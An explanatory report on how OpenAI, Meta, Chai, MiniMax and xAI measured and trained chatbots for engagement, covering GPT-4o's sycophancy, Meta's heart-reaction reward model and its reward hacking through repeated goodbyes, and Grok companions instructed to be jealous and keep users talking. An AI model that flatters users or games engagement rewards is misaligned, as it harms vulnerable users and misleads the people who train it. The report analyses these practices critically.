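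OpenAI thus rejected session length as a measure of success but kept the three counts of active users. This would remove part of the incentive to build something like Assistant B, whose slow, incomplete answers made each visit four times as long. But B's users also had to come back on two extra days a week to finish their tasks, which would raise its daily return figure. The break reminders did little to lower the counts OpenAI kept, because someone who stops after two hours and comes back the next morning adds one to the daily count on both days, as does someone who talks all night.

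OpenAI can count returning users directly, but it has to infer whether they did what they came to do. It wrote that it was improving how it measures "real-world usefulness over the long term" but did not describe the method. In April it had promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. If OpenAI judges that satisfaction by whether people keep using ChatGPT, it would be measuring retention, whereas asking people weeks later whether an answer helped would give it information that the usage counts don't include.

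### GPT-5, code orange and code red

OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model in August 2025. It was less validating than GPT-4o and challenged delusional thinking. Psychiatrists at Stanford and the nonprofit Common Sense Media found that GPT-5 detected mental health problems better than GPT-4o but still missed harmful patterns that built up over a long conversation. OpenAI tried to retire GPT-4o at the same time, but quickly restored access for paying subscribers because of strong protests.

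In October Turley declared a "code orange". According to four employees with access to his message, he told staff that OpenAI faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and that the new, safer version of ChatGPT wasn't connecting with users. The message linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. The evidence for this target comes from employees rather than a published document.

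A 5% increase in daily users may not take much. Suppose ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users each open it on three days a week, which would make about 343 million daily users. OpenAI could meet the goal by attracting another 40 million weekly users with the same habits, or by getting existing users to come back on one extra day about every seven weeks. The team could choose how to do that, and notifications, a friendlier tone or a better model could each work.

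Platformer's column *OpenAI is a normal company now* (2025) connects the target to the earlier changes. OpenAI had made ChatGPT less sycophantic after GPT-4o, which reduced engagement. It then spent much of the second half of 2025 looking for ways to increase engagement without bringing back the harm. ChatGPT's usage had been flat since the summer, while Google's Gemini grew from 450 million monthly users in July to 650 million in October.

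On December 1 Altman raised the alert level to "code red". Goldman (2025), citing The Information in *Sam Altman declares ‘Code Red’ as Google’s Gemini surges*, reported that he told staff to concentrate on improving ChatGPT and delay other work, including advertising. OpenAI was therefore willing to put off new revenue to make the assistant more appealing. The Wall Street Journal reported that Altman's memo also referred to user signals, which the newspaper compared to the side-by-side choices that had shaped GPT-4o.

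User signals can teach a model to be clearer or better organized as well as to flatter. The outcome depends on how much weight those signals get and which tests can still block a release. On paper, GPT-5.2, the first model released after the memo, did not look like a return to HH. OpenAI reported that it handled conversations about suicide and self-harm better than its predecessor and made 38% fewer factual errors. In January, OpenAI claimed record daily users but gave no number, so outsiders can't tell whether it met the 5% goal.

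### What a return rate measures

OpenAI has a reasonable argument for tracking whether people return. Users can switch to Gemini or Claude in a minute, so coming back is a more considered judgment than a thumbs-up. Someone who followed bad advice yesterday has a reason to stay away today, whereas a rating given on the spot can't reflect how the advice turned out. It is also hard to raise return rates with long-winded answers, which people tend to find annoying.

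But flattery may raise the return rate too. The test of HH is limited evidence for this, because it showed that HH increased daily return but not why. HH differed from earlier versions in its memory and data as well as its use of ratings, and people may return to an assistant that remembers their circumstances because they have less to explain.

The evidence from later in 2025 is more suggestive but also inconclusive. Engagement reportedly fell when OpenAI reduced the flattery, but Platformer gave no source for this, and its author has disclosed that his boyfriend works at Anthropic, a competitor. The fall could also have had other causes, since GPT-5 differed from GPT-4o in many other ways and Gemini was improving. Still, Turley's message supports the same interpretation, and he was the executive responsible for the product.

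Coming back to an assistant can be a good sign for most users and a bad one for a few. Suppose an assistant has a candid version and a flattering version. Of 1,000 users, 960 want practical help, and 480 of them come back on a given day whichever version they have. The other 40 mainly want validation, and 10 of them come back if they have the candid version, compared with 30 if they have the flattering one.

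| Users returning on a given day | Candid version | Flattering version |
|---|---|---|
| Want practical help (960 people) | 480 | 480 |
| Mainly want validation (40 people) | 10 | 30 |
| Total | 490 | 510 |

The flattering version's total is 4% higher, nearly enough to meet a goal like Turley's, and the entire increase comes from 4% of users. If OpenAI relied on the total, it would choose the worse version. It would still be right that return usually reflects usefulness, since most of the people who return to either version are getting practical help. A company can look for this problem by checking which users account for the increase, and especially how much of it comes from the heaviest users, who had the worst outcomes on average in a study by OpenAI and MIT.

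An experiment could separate the two explanations. OpenAI could train two versions that differ only in how readily they agree with people, assign users to them at random and compare how often those users return after several months. If the less agreeable version kept as many users, OpenAI could track daily return with less worry. OpenAI has the users and models to run such a test but has not published one.

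### The end of GPT-4o and the lawsuits

OpenAI retired GPT-4o on February 13, 2026, saying that traffic had dwindled and only 0.1% of ChatGPT's users still chose the model each day. That could be hundreds of thousands of people, and the figure probably understates demand, because only customers paying at least $20 a month could use GPT-4o and they had to select it from a submenu for every new chat. People briefed on the decision told the Wall Street Journal that OpenAI also retired the model because it had found the model's potential for harm difficult to contain.

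More than 20,000 people signed petitions over the retirement of GPT-4o. Brandon Estrella, a marketer in Arizona, credits the model with talking him out of a suicide attempt and inspiring him to repair his relationship with his parents. The Human Line Project, a support group, has compiled 300 cases of chatbot-related delusions and says that most involve GPT-4o. This is not enough to show that GPT-4o was worse than its rivals, since many cases would be expected to involve the default model of the most popular chatbot. Someone who feels the model saved their life and someone whose delusion it encourages may both return every day, and usage figures would include both without distinguishing them.

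By November 2025 OpenAI faced five wrongful-death lawsuits. One was from the parents of Adam Raine, a California teenager who had discussed suicide with ChatGPT before his death in April. After they sued, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could "degrade" in long conversations. In early 2026 a California judge consolidated 13 suits over suicides, suicide attempts, mental breakdowns and at least one killing.

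Lawyers for the victims allege that engagement and prolonged conversations came before safety in GPT-4o. OpenAI calls the cases "incredibly heartbreaking" and says it continues to train ChatGPT to recognize and respond to distress. The employees' accounts support the allegation about engagement insofar as daily return counted in HH's favor, but they do not show that anyone at OpenAI set out to prolong conversations. Lawsuits made Google's emails and Meta's time goals public, and the results of the HH test would be at least as informative if released.

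### Advertising, time spent and investors

Unlike a flat subscription, advertising could give OpenAI a reason to want longer conversations. When OpenAI announced its $122 billion round in March 2026, it told investors that its advertising pilot had passed $100 million in annualized revenue in under six weeks. The company was then earning $2 billion a month, so ads made up about 0.4% of its revenue. *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027* (Kitson, 2026) reports that the company's president, Greg Brockman, said in November that business customers now provide most of the revenue. Both facts limit the pressure from advertising for now, though ads could matter more for the free version of ChatGPT than for the company as a whole.

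The March announcement also promoted ChatGPT's lead in total time spent, less than eight months after OpenAI told users that it did not measure success by time spent. A company can report a figure to investors without making it a target for its teams, and there is no evidence that OpenAI did so with time spent. But investors who read the announcement would reasonably conclude that more time spent is good news.

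The link between investors and the GPT-4o updates is weaker than the link between return rates and the release of HH. Hill and Valentino-DeVries wrote that OpenAI was under enormous pressure to justify its valuation and the billions it needs from investors. Goldman wrote that the company had to keep subscription revenue growing to satisfy investors. These are reporters' descriptions of the company's situation, and neither article quotes an instruction to raise daily return for investors' sake. Turley gave competition as the reason for code orange.

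OpenAI's executives made the connection to investors more directly in 2026. *OpenAI will go public in 2027, or sooner, its CFO says* (Dina, 2026) reported that the finance chief, Sarah Friar, told staff in August that the company would go public in 2027, or sooner if growth held up. Brockman's December memo cited the scrutiny that a public company faces as a reason to put revenue ahead of weekly users.

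## Meta AI: training on reactions and engagement

Most of the evidence about how user signals shaped ChatGPT comes from OpenAI's explanations after the GPT-4o updates and from employees who talked to reporters. Meta's researchers have published two technical papers on how the company trains its chatbots, including many of the settings and test results. One covers Meta AI, the general assistant in Meta's apps. The other covers chatbot characters that people create and share on Instagram, Messenger and WhatsApp, and its stated goal is to increase engagement.

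### Meta AI's users on earnings calls

Meta told investors in October 2025 that Meta AI had more than a billion monthly users, according to TipRanks' *Meta says capital expenditures dollar growth will be notably larger in FY26*. Billions of people use the apps that contain the assistant, so many can try it without installing anything.

The next figures were growth rates. In Meta's *Second Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026), Mark Zuckerberg said that the number of people using the assistant each day had risen by 60% since the company rebuilt it around a new model, Muse Spark. He did not give the number itself, so daily users could have gone from 100 million to 160 million or from 300 million to 480 million. On the same call, chief financial officer Susan Li said that Meta's revenue depends on how engaging its products are and how well it earns money from that engagement. She was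 describing the whole company, but investors hear the assistant's figures in that context.

In October 2026 Zuckerberg reported that the time each person spent with Meta AI had doubled since April, when Meta began releasing its new models. The figure comes from a Chinese translation of the earnings call, Eastmoney's *Muse点燃AI增长新叙事！Meta财报会* (2026). A year earlier, OpenAI had told its users that less time in ChatGPT was often a sign that the product worked. The doubling could mean that users began bringing Meta AI longer tasks, or that they needed more time for the same ones.

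Meta also has a newer product called Muse, a personal agent that can shop and work with a user's email and calendar. *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates* (Veiga, 2026) reports that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts since August. According to Eastmoney, about 25% of them use it on any given day, or roughly 2.5 million people. Zuckerberg said early retention was more than twice that of Threads, Meta's text-posting app, at the same stage. These figures are more informative than a monthly count because they show how many people who tried the product kept using it.

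Zuckerberg expects Muse to earn subscription fees and commissions from merchants on the purchases it arranges. A commission does not depend on how long the purchase takes. Meta therefore has less reason to prolong conversations than it would if advertising funded Muse, but it does have a reason to encourage buying.

### Why Meta chose the heart

Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, wanted to train Meta AI on its users' behavior. Developers usually rely on paid annotators who judge answers by written guidelines, but the researchers argued that these judgments may not match what ordinary users want. They listed several signals they could use instead, including thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and whether a person continued the conversation or came back the next day. They chose the heart emoji, which users can add by pressing and holding a reply.

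Hearts were plentiful enough in total, their meaning was clear, and they predicted retention. The researchers counted new users as retained if they were active between 8 and 14 days after their first day. They then used logistic regression, which relates a yes-or-no outcome to other measurements, to compare retention with the share of first-day replies that a user had marked with each reaction. They controlled for factors including how many prompts the user had sent and how many images they had requested that day.

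The results are odds ratios, where the odds of retention are the probability of staying divided by the probability of leaving:

| A 10-percentage-point higher share of | Odds of retention multiplied by |
|---|---|
| Hearts | 1.08 |
| Thumbs-up | 1.05 |
| Thumbs-down | 0.93 |

If 20% of new users normally stay, the odds of staying are 0.20 ÷ 0.80 = 0.25. Multiplying by 1.08 gives odds of 0.27, or a retention rate of about 21.3%. So a user who hearted ten more of every hundred replies would be 1.3 percentage points more likely to stay.

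The correlation between hearts and return visits may reflect the kind of person who leaves hearts. Users who are cheerful or mainly want company might give more hearts and also return more often. An assistant that learned to get more hearts would not necessarily keep users longer.

### A model that predicts hearts

Users put a heart on only about one reply in a thousand. Han and colleagues assembled a million examples from real conversations and deliberately included far more hearts than usual, so that 100,000 of the replies had one. Each example contained the user's latest prompt, the reply and up to ten earlier turns of conversation. With these they trained a reward model, P[Love], to estimate the probability that a reply would get a heart. Training reduced this penalty, averaged over the examples:

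penalty = −[s × ln p + (1 − s) × ln(1 − p)]

Here p is the predicted probability, and s is 1 if the user left a heart and 0 otherwise. For a reply that got a heart, the loss is 0.22 if the model predicted 0.8 and 2.30 if it predicted 0.1, so the model reduces its loss by giving high scores to the kinds of replies that people gave hearts to.

P[Love] predicted hearts well. Given one reply with a heart and one without, it scored the first higher about 85% of the time. Its average scores for ten earlier versions of Meta's chat model, each run on the same 10,000 prompts, had a 0.95 correlation with the changes in hearts that Meta had seen in A/B tests. The researchers proposed using the score, together with separate checks on helpfulness, accuracy and safety, to stop the release of models that users would like less.

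P[Love] was a poor measure of anything but tone. It could barely distinguish factual replies from false ones, and it sometimes gave low scores to proper refusals, because people seldom react with a heart when the assistant refuses a request. Filtering the training data to correct the scores for refusals helped only slightly. The researchers relied on a separate safety reward to protect refusals.

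Training started from Llama 3 70B, one of Meta's language models, and used three reward models, for helpfulness, safety and heart reactions. Each had its own set of prompts. The assistant wrote four answers to a prompt, the reward model for that set scored them, and training moved the assistant toward the best one. A penalty kept it from drifting too far from the original model.

The researchers made three versions that differed only in the weight on hearts, which was 0, 0.1 or 0.3. All three had a weight of 0.7 on helpfulness and 0.3 on safety, so hearts made up 0%, about 9% or about 23% of the total weight.

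### More hearts and more goodbyes

Meta then gave the three versions to randomly chosen users and collected at least a million prompts for each. The hearts came from this A/B test, while the helpfulness and safety results came from fixed sets of prompts:

| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on hearts | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Hearts per million replies | about 1,000 | about 1,097 | about 1,280 |
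| Change in hearts | | +9.7% | +28% |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The 28% increase is well beyond what chance would produce. The 9.7% increase is less certain because its 95% confidence interval runs from about 7 to 187 extra hearts per million replies. Han and colleagues calculated these intervals as if every prompt were independent, but one person can send many prompts and leave several hearts, so the true uncertainty is probably larger.

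They put the loss of helpfulness at 4% for the moderate version and 16% for the aggressive one. These percentages are hard to interpret because the helpfulness scores have no natural zero, so adding 10 to every score would shrink the percentages without changing which answers are better. The differences between scores are more meaningful because the helpfulness model uses the kind of formula that relates score gaps to preferences in training on side-by-side choices. By that formula, a gap of 0.25 means annotators would prefer the baseline's answer to the aggressive version's about 56% of the time, compared with about 52% for the moderate version. Both figures are rough, since they apply the formula to averages, but they suggest a noticeable loss in the aggressive version and a small one in the moderate version.

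The optimized versions used a more cheerful tone and more exclamation marks, but reply length hardly changed. Heart reactions rose most in role-playing, relationship support and casual companionship.

The goodbyes arose because people often leave a heart as they finish a conversation. In the training data, a reply containing "bye" was twice as likely as average to have one, so training for hearts taught the assistant to say goodbye. When one user typed gibberish several times, the aggressive version said goodbye repeatedly, and some replies to a greeting were farewells. Engineers call this reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way that defeats the score's purpose. The researchers saw repeated goodbyes only in the aggressive version and considered the moderate one a healthy balance.

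Both optimized versions also ended about half as many replies with a follow-up question as the baseline did. Such questions invite an answer, so a company that wanted longer conversations would want more of them. Meta had chosen hearts partly because they predicted retention, but training on them made the assistant quicker to close a conversation. The researchers warned that this sort of reward hacking could please people in the short term but reduce long-term engagement.

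Asking fewer questions can be good or bad for the user. In one example, a person told the assistant that their day was going badly. The baseline asked what was on their mind, while the reply that P[Love] scored higher offered encouragement and a list of resources. The question would probably have been better for someone who wanted to talk.

The experiment is also unlikely to have changed retention much. The aggressive version raised hearts from 0.1% to 0.128% of replies, a gain of 0.028 percentage points, whereas the odds ratio of 1.08 is for a gain of ten points. Even if hearts caused people to stay, the odds of staying would rise by about 0.02%. If 20% of new users normally stay, Meta would keep about 34 more per million. The change in tone could have had a larger effect, in either direction, but the researchers did not publish retention for the three groups. They listed it among the signals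 to explore later and noted that such long-term outcomes are much harder to predict from a single reply.

### Characters built for engagement

The second paper, *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026), is clearer about its purpose, which is to improve the "breadth and depth" of engagement with social chatbots. Chai, which makes companion chatbots, had already run a retention experiment, but Meta's characters were available inside some of the world's most popular apps. *CharacterFlywheel* contrasts these characters with assistants such as ChatGPT, which people expect to be knowledgeable and truthful. People use the characters for entertainment and company, so an enjoyable conversation may be what they want.

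The two measures are:

breadth = average, over all users in the group, of (days active ÷ days in the test)

depth = total engagement of the group ÷ number of users with any engagement

For depth, an appendix gives a user's "total sends" as an example of what Meta adds up, presumably messages. Suppose a group has four users and the test lasts seven days:

| User | Days active | Messages sent |
|---|---|---|
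| Ana | 7 | 70 |
| Ben | 2 | 10 |
| Chloe | 1 | 4 |
| Dev | 0 | 0 |

Breadth is (7 + 2 + 1 + 0) ÷ (4 × 7), or about 36%. The daily counts of active users also add up to 10, so average DAU is 10 ÷ 7, or about 1.4. Dividing that by the four users gives the same 36%. Breadth is therefore average DAU divided by the number of users in the test. If two groups are the same size, 8.8% higher breadth means 8.8% higher average DAU.

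Depth is 84 ÷ 3, or 28 messages, because Dev isn't counted. This exclusion makes depth easy to misread on its own. If Chloe stopped using the characters, depth would rise to 80 ÷ 2, or 40, although nobody had written more. Breadth would show the loss by falling to 32%, so it helps that Meta reported both.

### Whether a user replies within ten minutes

Breadth and depth can't be used to score individual replies, so Nie and colleagues had annotators compare pairs of replies and choose the more engaging one. A preference model trained on these choices supplied the main reward. The researchers preferred annotators' choices to user signals because they could control the quality of the annotation data.

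They also trained models to predict several user signals. The one closest to session length, which they call p(continue), estimates whether the user will continue the conversation within ten minutes of a reply. They took this as a sign that the reply was engaging and satisfying, although people also write again to correct a mistake. Hearts tend to come at the end of a conversation, whereas p(continue) is low for replies that end one, so the two signals probably reward opposite habits.

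Meta used p(continue), along with a prediction of thumbs-up reactions, only to help rank training examples. The procedure, called rejection sampling, has four steps:

1. Take a prompt from a real conversation.
2. Have a model write several possible replies.
3. Score the replies and select the best one.
4. Add it to the training data if its score is above a set threshold.

The next version then learns to imitate the replies that passed. A reply could therefore get into the training data partly because it was likely to keep someone talking. But the researchers did not use p(continue) as a reward in reinforcement learning, which would have pushed the model much harder toward such replies. They also did not publish how much p(continue) counted in the ranking.

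Their reasons for this restraint resemble the findings about hearts. Users tend to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when flattery and thanks are common. The researchers noted that this reproduced the sycophancy OpenAI had found in ChatGPT. Users also skip the thumbs-up when a chatbot asks a useful clarifying question and give it to the final answer. A model trained on that signal would learn to ask fewer questions and write wordier replies.

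### Fifteen versions and one failure

Meta developed 15 versions from early 2024 to spring 2025. It tested the first seven mostly with annotators and internal users before the public launch in July 2024. Each of the other eight then went through a seven-day A/B test, typically with 10% of traffic for the new version and 10% for the existing one:

| Version | Change in breadth | Change in depth |
|---|---|---|
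| 8 | −0.4% | +3.5% |
| 9 | +1.7% | +1.4% |
| 10 | +2.1% | +3.8% |
| 11 | +4.5% | +18.2% |
| 12 | +0.05% | −2.9% |
| 13 | +2.1% | +19.4% |
| 14 | +8.8% | +11.2% |
| 15 | +0.4% | +5.0% |

Six of the eight versions improved both measures, according to the detailed results from Nie and colleagues. Their text says seven, but version 8 had slightly lower breadth. Four of the six (versions 10, 11, 13 and 14) had gains on both measures that were too large for chance to easily explain.

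If every gain had lasted and built on the one before, the eight updates together would have raised breadth by about 21% and depth by about 74%. These totals are probably too high, because early gains can fade, and the researchers caution that the models did not cause all of the growth in engagement over the period. Even so, the tests show that a company can train a chatbot to be used more and measure the result, and they are much stronger evidence than OpenAI has published about HH, the withdrawn GPT-4o update.

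Version 12 failed because Meta had trained it too hard on its reward model. Before each release, Meta calculated a win rate, which was how often the reward model scored the new version's reply higher than the old one's. Version 12 won 70.7% of the time on prompts from the public, the highest rate of any version, but only 43.7% on prompts from internal users, so by that second measure it was worse than its predecessor. It had learned to score well on familiar kinds of conversation, but real users wrote slightly less to it. This is an example of Goodhart's law, because the reward model's score became a less reliable measure of quality once Meta trained the assistant to maximize it.

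Afterward the researchers set a limit of 65% for the win rate, with 60% as the ideal. They report that later versions stayed within the limit, but version 14 had a win rate of 68.1% on public prompts and the largest gain in breadth of any version. Version 11 had also exceeded 65% and done well. The gap in win rate between the two sets of prompts seems to be a better warning. It was 27 points for version 12, but about 11 for version 14 and 3 for version 11.

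The limit keeps a faulty reward model from reducing engagement, but it doesn't protect users from characters that engage them too much. A version that kept people up late every night could pass if its win rate was moderate. Meta had separate safety checks on prompts, replies and new models, but these were for unsafe content.

### Better at following instructions, and shorter

Other measures improved along with engagement. A language model judged that 26.6% of replies in version 2 broke the character's instructions, for instance by using the wrong tone, compared with 5.8% in version 8. Scores on IFEval, a general test of following instructions, rose from 59.2% to 84.8% before the launch. Over the last three versions, the share of Spanish conversations in which the character answered in the right language rose from 58% to 98%. Unnecessary refusals in internal conversations fell from 19.6% to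 14.6% over the whole project.

These improvements benefit users, and they show that a team can pursue engagement without giving up everything else. They are weaker evidence that pursuing engagement caused the improvements, because Nie and colleagues had also asked annotators to mark replies that broke a character's instructions and rewrite them when necessary, and most of the improvement came before the public launch. Version 7 did worse on a test of difficult mathematics, scoring 50.5% compared with 68.0% for the Llama model it was based on, though few people use invented characters for mathematics.

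The researchers also tried to keep the models from winning by superficial means. They tracked how the replies annotators chose differed from the ones they rejected in length, use of lists and emojis, and stock phrases such as "OMG". If the chosen replies were consistently longer, the reward model might learn to prefer long replies. They therefore filtered out pairs that differed too much in length or number of emojis. They also limited any one character to 3% of the training conversations, so that a few very popular ones could not shape the model for everyone.

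As a result, replies did not get longer, and the average fell from about 52 tokens (words or pieces of words) in the first version to 45 in the last. Unlike Assistant B, Meta did not get its gains from long answers that take more time to read.

Adjusting the reward was not enough to control style. In one experiment, the researchers removed all emojis from replies before the reward model scored them, so using emojis could not raise the score. The average number of emojis in a reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 during training because the chatbot was copying the style of earlier messages in the conversation, so the researchers also had to clean up the conversations used as prompts. To find difficult prompts, they first picked those with the lowest average scores, but this gave them four times too many role-playing and romantic conversations. They switched to prompts on which the quality of replies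 varied most.

The share of replies with positive sentiment rose from 47% in the first version to 63% in the eighth. The researchers describe the change as more uplifting and supportive, though some of it could be flattery. Their published measurements include preachiness, unnecessary refusals and badly formatted text, but no test for sycophancy.

### Pictures and messages that nobody requested

Meta also raised engagement through product features. Version 9 let people ask a character for an image, which increased breadth by 1.7% over a text-only version. In version 10, characters could send images without a request when the model predicted that a picture would enrich the conversation. Nie and colleagues call this the main reason for version 10's further 2.1% gain, although that version included other improvements.

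Users receive such images during conversations they have chosen to have. Meta has also reportedly tested chatbots that send unprompted follow-up messages to raise retention. *CharacterFlywheel* describes no such messages, so its results can't show whether they brought people back or whether people wanted them.

Breadth would be a bad way to judge a test of that kind. If a message got a single reply from Dev, the inactive user in the example, breadth would rise from 36% to 39%. Depth would fall from 28 messages to about 21, because Dev would now count as an active user with only one message. A team that looked mainly at breadth would consider the test a success, even if Dev had replied only to ask the character to stop.

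### Whether users were better off

Neither group of researchers reported asking users whether they got what they wanted or were later glad of the time they spent. Han and colleagues acknowledged that hearts are a proxy for satisfaction. They also measured helpfulness, but with a reward model trained on annotators' judgments. Nie and colleagues describe the characters as centered on "entertainment, social connections and well-being". Their tests covered how often and how much people used the characters and the quality of the replies, but not well-being.

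The omission affects how to interpret version 12, which Meta called a setback because people wrote less to it. Meta was probably right, given the signs that the model had overfitted. But a version that helped someone settle a worry in ten messages instead of thirty would also have lowered depth, and would have been judged a failure by the same test.

Averages also don't show which users are sending the extra messages. In the example, Ana sends 70 of the 84 messages. If she sent half as many again and no one else changed, depth would rise from 28 to about 40, an increase of more than 40%. Meta's 19.4% gain in depth could come from many people having slightly longer conversations or from a small number who talk to a character for hours. Outsiders can't tell which, because the researchers published only the averages.

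## Companion chatbots and Grok: time spent as a selling point

Meta put its characters inside apps that people already used for other things. Smaller companies sell conversation through companion chatbots, which people talk to for friendship, romance, role-play or comfort. A long session may be just what a companion's user wanted, whereas with a tax assistant it often means that something has gone wrong. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) points out that many companion apps have session lengths that rival those of gaming platforms but lose many of their users in the long run.

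### How Chai chose replies that kept people talking

Chai's app offers characters that act as friends, mentors or figures from fiction. Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, described how the company used its customers' behavior to make these characters more engaging. The figure they most wanted to raise was day-30 retention, the share of new users who are active on the thirtieth day after their first conversation. Because each test of retention takes a month, they also used a quicker measure:

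mean conversation length = messages sent by users ÷ number of conversations

Their chatbot was a version of GPT-J, a language model that is tiny by today's standards. It had learned from novels, because training on ordinary dialogue made its replies bland. The method had three steps:

1. Label replies in stored conversations by what the user did next. One label marked a reply as engaging if the user kept writing after it. Another marked it as engaging if the user did not press the button that asks for a different reply.
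2. Train a reward model to predict the label from the reply and the conversation before it.
3. Each time a user writes, have the chatbot produce four replies, and send only the one with the highest score.

This did not retrain the chatbot, but it changed the chatbot's behavior for users by changing the replies they saw. Chai applied its prediction to every reply that users in the test received, whereas Meta later used a similar prediction, whether the user would continue within ten minutes, only to help rank training examples.

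The first label is flawed because it doesn't distinguish users who leave bored from those who leave because they got what they needed. If a reply counts as engaging only when the user sends at least two more messages, the last two replies in a ten-message conversation count as failures in both cases.

Irvine and colleagues compared three reward models with the plain chatbot for thirty days, giving each version to a separate group of new users. Their retention tests used groups of at least 10,000:

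| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Requests for a different reply | Day-30 retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user keeps writing | +23.6% | −8.7% | +12.1% |
| The user does not ask for a different reply | +3.6% | −7.9% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | −8.2% | +30.3% |

These are relative changes. If 10% of new users would normally be active on day 30, a 30.3% increase brings the share to about 13%.

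The researchers' summary says that the method made conversations up to 70% longer and that this "translates to" a gain in retention of more than 30%. But the version that raised retention by 30% made conversations only 17% longer, and the version that lengthened conversations most in this test did the least for retention. Each retention figure has a stated error of about 4.5 percentage points, so the 12.6-point gap between the first two rows is probably real.

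Requests for a different reply fell by about the same amount in all three versions, so they can't explain the difference in retention. One possible reason is that a chatbot trained to get users to send another message can do so in ways that don't make them want to return, such as leaving a story unfinished. Session length was a poor guide even to Chai's own commercial goal, although its product is designed for long conversations.

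Conversation length did partly reflect quality. When the researchers delayed replies by one second, conversations became 3% shorter, and a two-second delay made them 6% shorter. Star ratings were less useful than might be expected. About 84% of rated replies had the maximum of four stars, and a reward model trained to predict four-star replies lengthened conversations by only 1.2%, well within the margin of error.

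Chai ran and reported the tests itself, and the paper is unfinished in places, with an "X%" where a result should be. It still documents the target, the training decision and the effect on users. The researchers gave a general commercial reason for wanting to retain users but did not discuss what Chai told its investors.

### Talkie and Xingye in MiniMax's prospectus

MiniMax, a Chinese AI developer, runs a companion app called Talkie for international users and a version called Xingye for China. It launched both in 2023. The draft prospectus that MiniMax prepared for its stock market listing in Hong Kong gives figures for the two apps together:

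| | 2023 | 2024 | First nine months of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average monthly users | 2.9 million | 14.7 million | 20.1 million |
| New users | 10.4 million | 85.6 million | 51.0 million |
| Paying users | 0.12 million | 0.59 million | 1.39 million |
| Revenue | $0.8 million | $19.5 million | $18.8 million |
| Advertising as a share of revenue | 0% | 75% | 60% |

MiniMax counts a device as a monthly user if it performs at least one action in the app during the month, so someone who uses the app on a phone and a tablet can be counted twice. The key operating data in the prospectus summary cover users and payments but not time spent.

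Talkie and Xingye gained 51 million new users in nine months, but their average monthly audience was only about 5 million larger than in 2024. Some of the "new" users were existing ones with new phones. Even so, most people who tried either app must have stopped using it fairly soon, which fits what De Freitas and colleagues wrote about companion apps in general. The people who remain are the ones who like long conversations, which may partly explain the high average session lengths.

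Advertising gives MiniMax a reason to want users to spend more time on its products, because it records ad revenue when a user views or clicks on an ad, according to its prospectus. The company told investors that it expected advertising to keep contributing as its "user base and engagement levels expand". This statement links engagement to revenue but doesn't establish that any team had an engagement target.

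The incentive to lengthen sessions was also weakening. Advertising brought in about 56 cents per monthly user over the first nine months of 2025, down from 80 cents in the same period of 2024, while subscription revenue more than doubled. A subscription business mainly needs people to renew, and Chai's day-30 retention is a closer measure of that than session length.

Investors may hear growth attributed to engagement when it had other causes. In a note to clients, the broker Emperor Capital (2026) credited the 143% rise in MiniMax's consumer revenue in 2025 partly to higher user engagement. But in the first nine months of that year, about 70% of the increase came from Hailuo AI, a video-making tool, and about a fifth from Talkie and Xingye.

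Companies can also attract users through what they let characters say. A MiniMax product manager told the Chinese news outlet 36Kr that 80% of the users of Glow, an earlier MiniMax app, created borderline or explicit content with their characters. KrASIA's *Talkie’s global traction puts MiniMax in AI’s top tier, but risks loom*, which reported the remark, judged that catering to this demand had helped the company's consumer products early on.

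### Grok's companions and "user active seconds"

In January 2025 Elon Musk wrote that X should maximize only the seconds people did not regret. Within months he was promoting a simpler measure for xAI's chatbot, Grok, according to *Elon Musk’s xAI mission tried to boost users*, a Washington Post investigation by Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin. Two people told the reporters that in meeting after meeting Musk championed "user active seconds", the time people spend conversing with the chatbot. He had left his government post earlier in 2025 and begun pressing staff to make Grok more popular. Musk and xAI did not respond to the newspaper's request for comment.

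The sources described a measure that the head of the company cared about and that staff would have had good reason to treat as a goal. They did not describe a numerical target or deadline that any team had to meet.

Weeks after Musk's arrival, xAI released Ani, an anime-style companion. The Post obtained source code from Grok's website, verified it, and found the standing instructions for Ani and other companions. Developers place these instructions ahead of every conversation, so they can change how a chatbot behaves without retraining it. Ani was told to be "EXTREMELY JEALOUS" and to expect the user's "UNDIVIDED ADORATION". Another companion was told to leave people "breathless and wanting more right now", and a third to offer a fun question or a random story whenever the conversation stalled.

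The reporters also found changes in how xAI trained Grok. The company had at first advised staff on several teams to skip sexual material when reviewing Grok's output, so that the model would not learn to produce it. Two people said xAI had dropped that rule by the summer of 2025, and one employee said the team working on Grok's audio regularly trained it on sexually explicit conversations.

The instructions are the best evidence because the reporters checked the code. They show that someone at xAI wanted the companions to hold people's attention, but the article quotes no message linking that aim to user active seconds. A scriptwriter for a video game might also tell a character to change the subject when a conversation stalls. The jealousy is harder to explain as ordinary entertainment because it gives users a reason to feel bad about leaving, though some may enjoy the drama. Ani may also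 have had a different commercial purpose. Big Technology, a newsletter, reported that men made up 82% of Grok's weekly users over six months, compared with about half of ChatGPT's, and described the companion as a feature meant to attract them.

Grok's popularity did grow, but partly during a scandal that no company should want. In December 2025 xAI built its image-editing tools into X, and people used them to digitally undress real women in photographs. The Centre for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit, estimated that Grok produced 3 million sexualized images in eleven days, including 23,000 that appeared to depict children. Siddiqui and colleagues reported that downloads of the Grok app were 72% higher in the first 19 days of January than in the same part of December. Some people presumably downloaded it because of the scandal. Musk boasted about Grok's position in the app stores, while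 authorities in California, Britain and the European Union opened investigations.

SpaceX, which by then owned xAI, published its prospectus in May 2026. The company counted about 550 million monthly users across Grok and X combined as of March 31, 2026, of whom about 117 million (21%) "used Grok's AI features". That count probably includes people who use Grok inside X, for instance to ask about a post, so it could be far larger than the audience for the app or for Ani. About 1.9 million people paid for a SuperGrok subscription, according to Social Media Today, or 1.6% of those who used Grok. Another 4.4 million paid for X's premium tiers.

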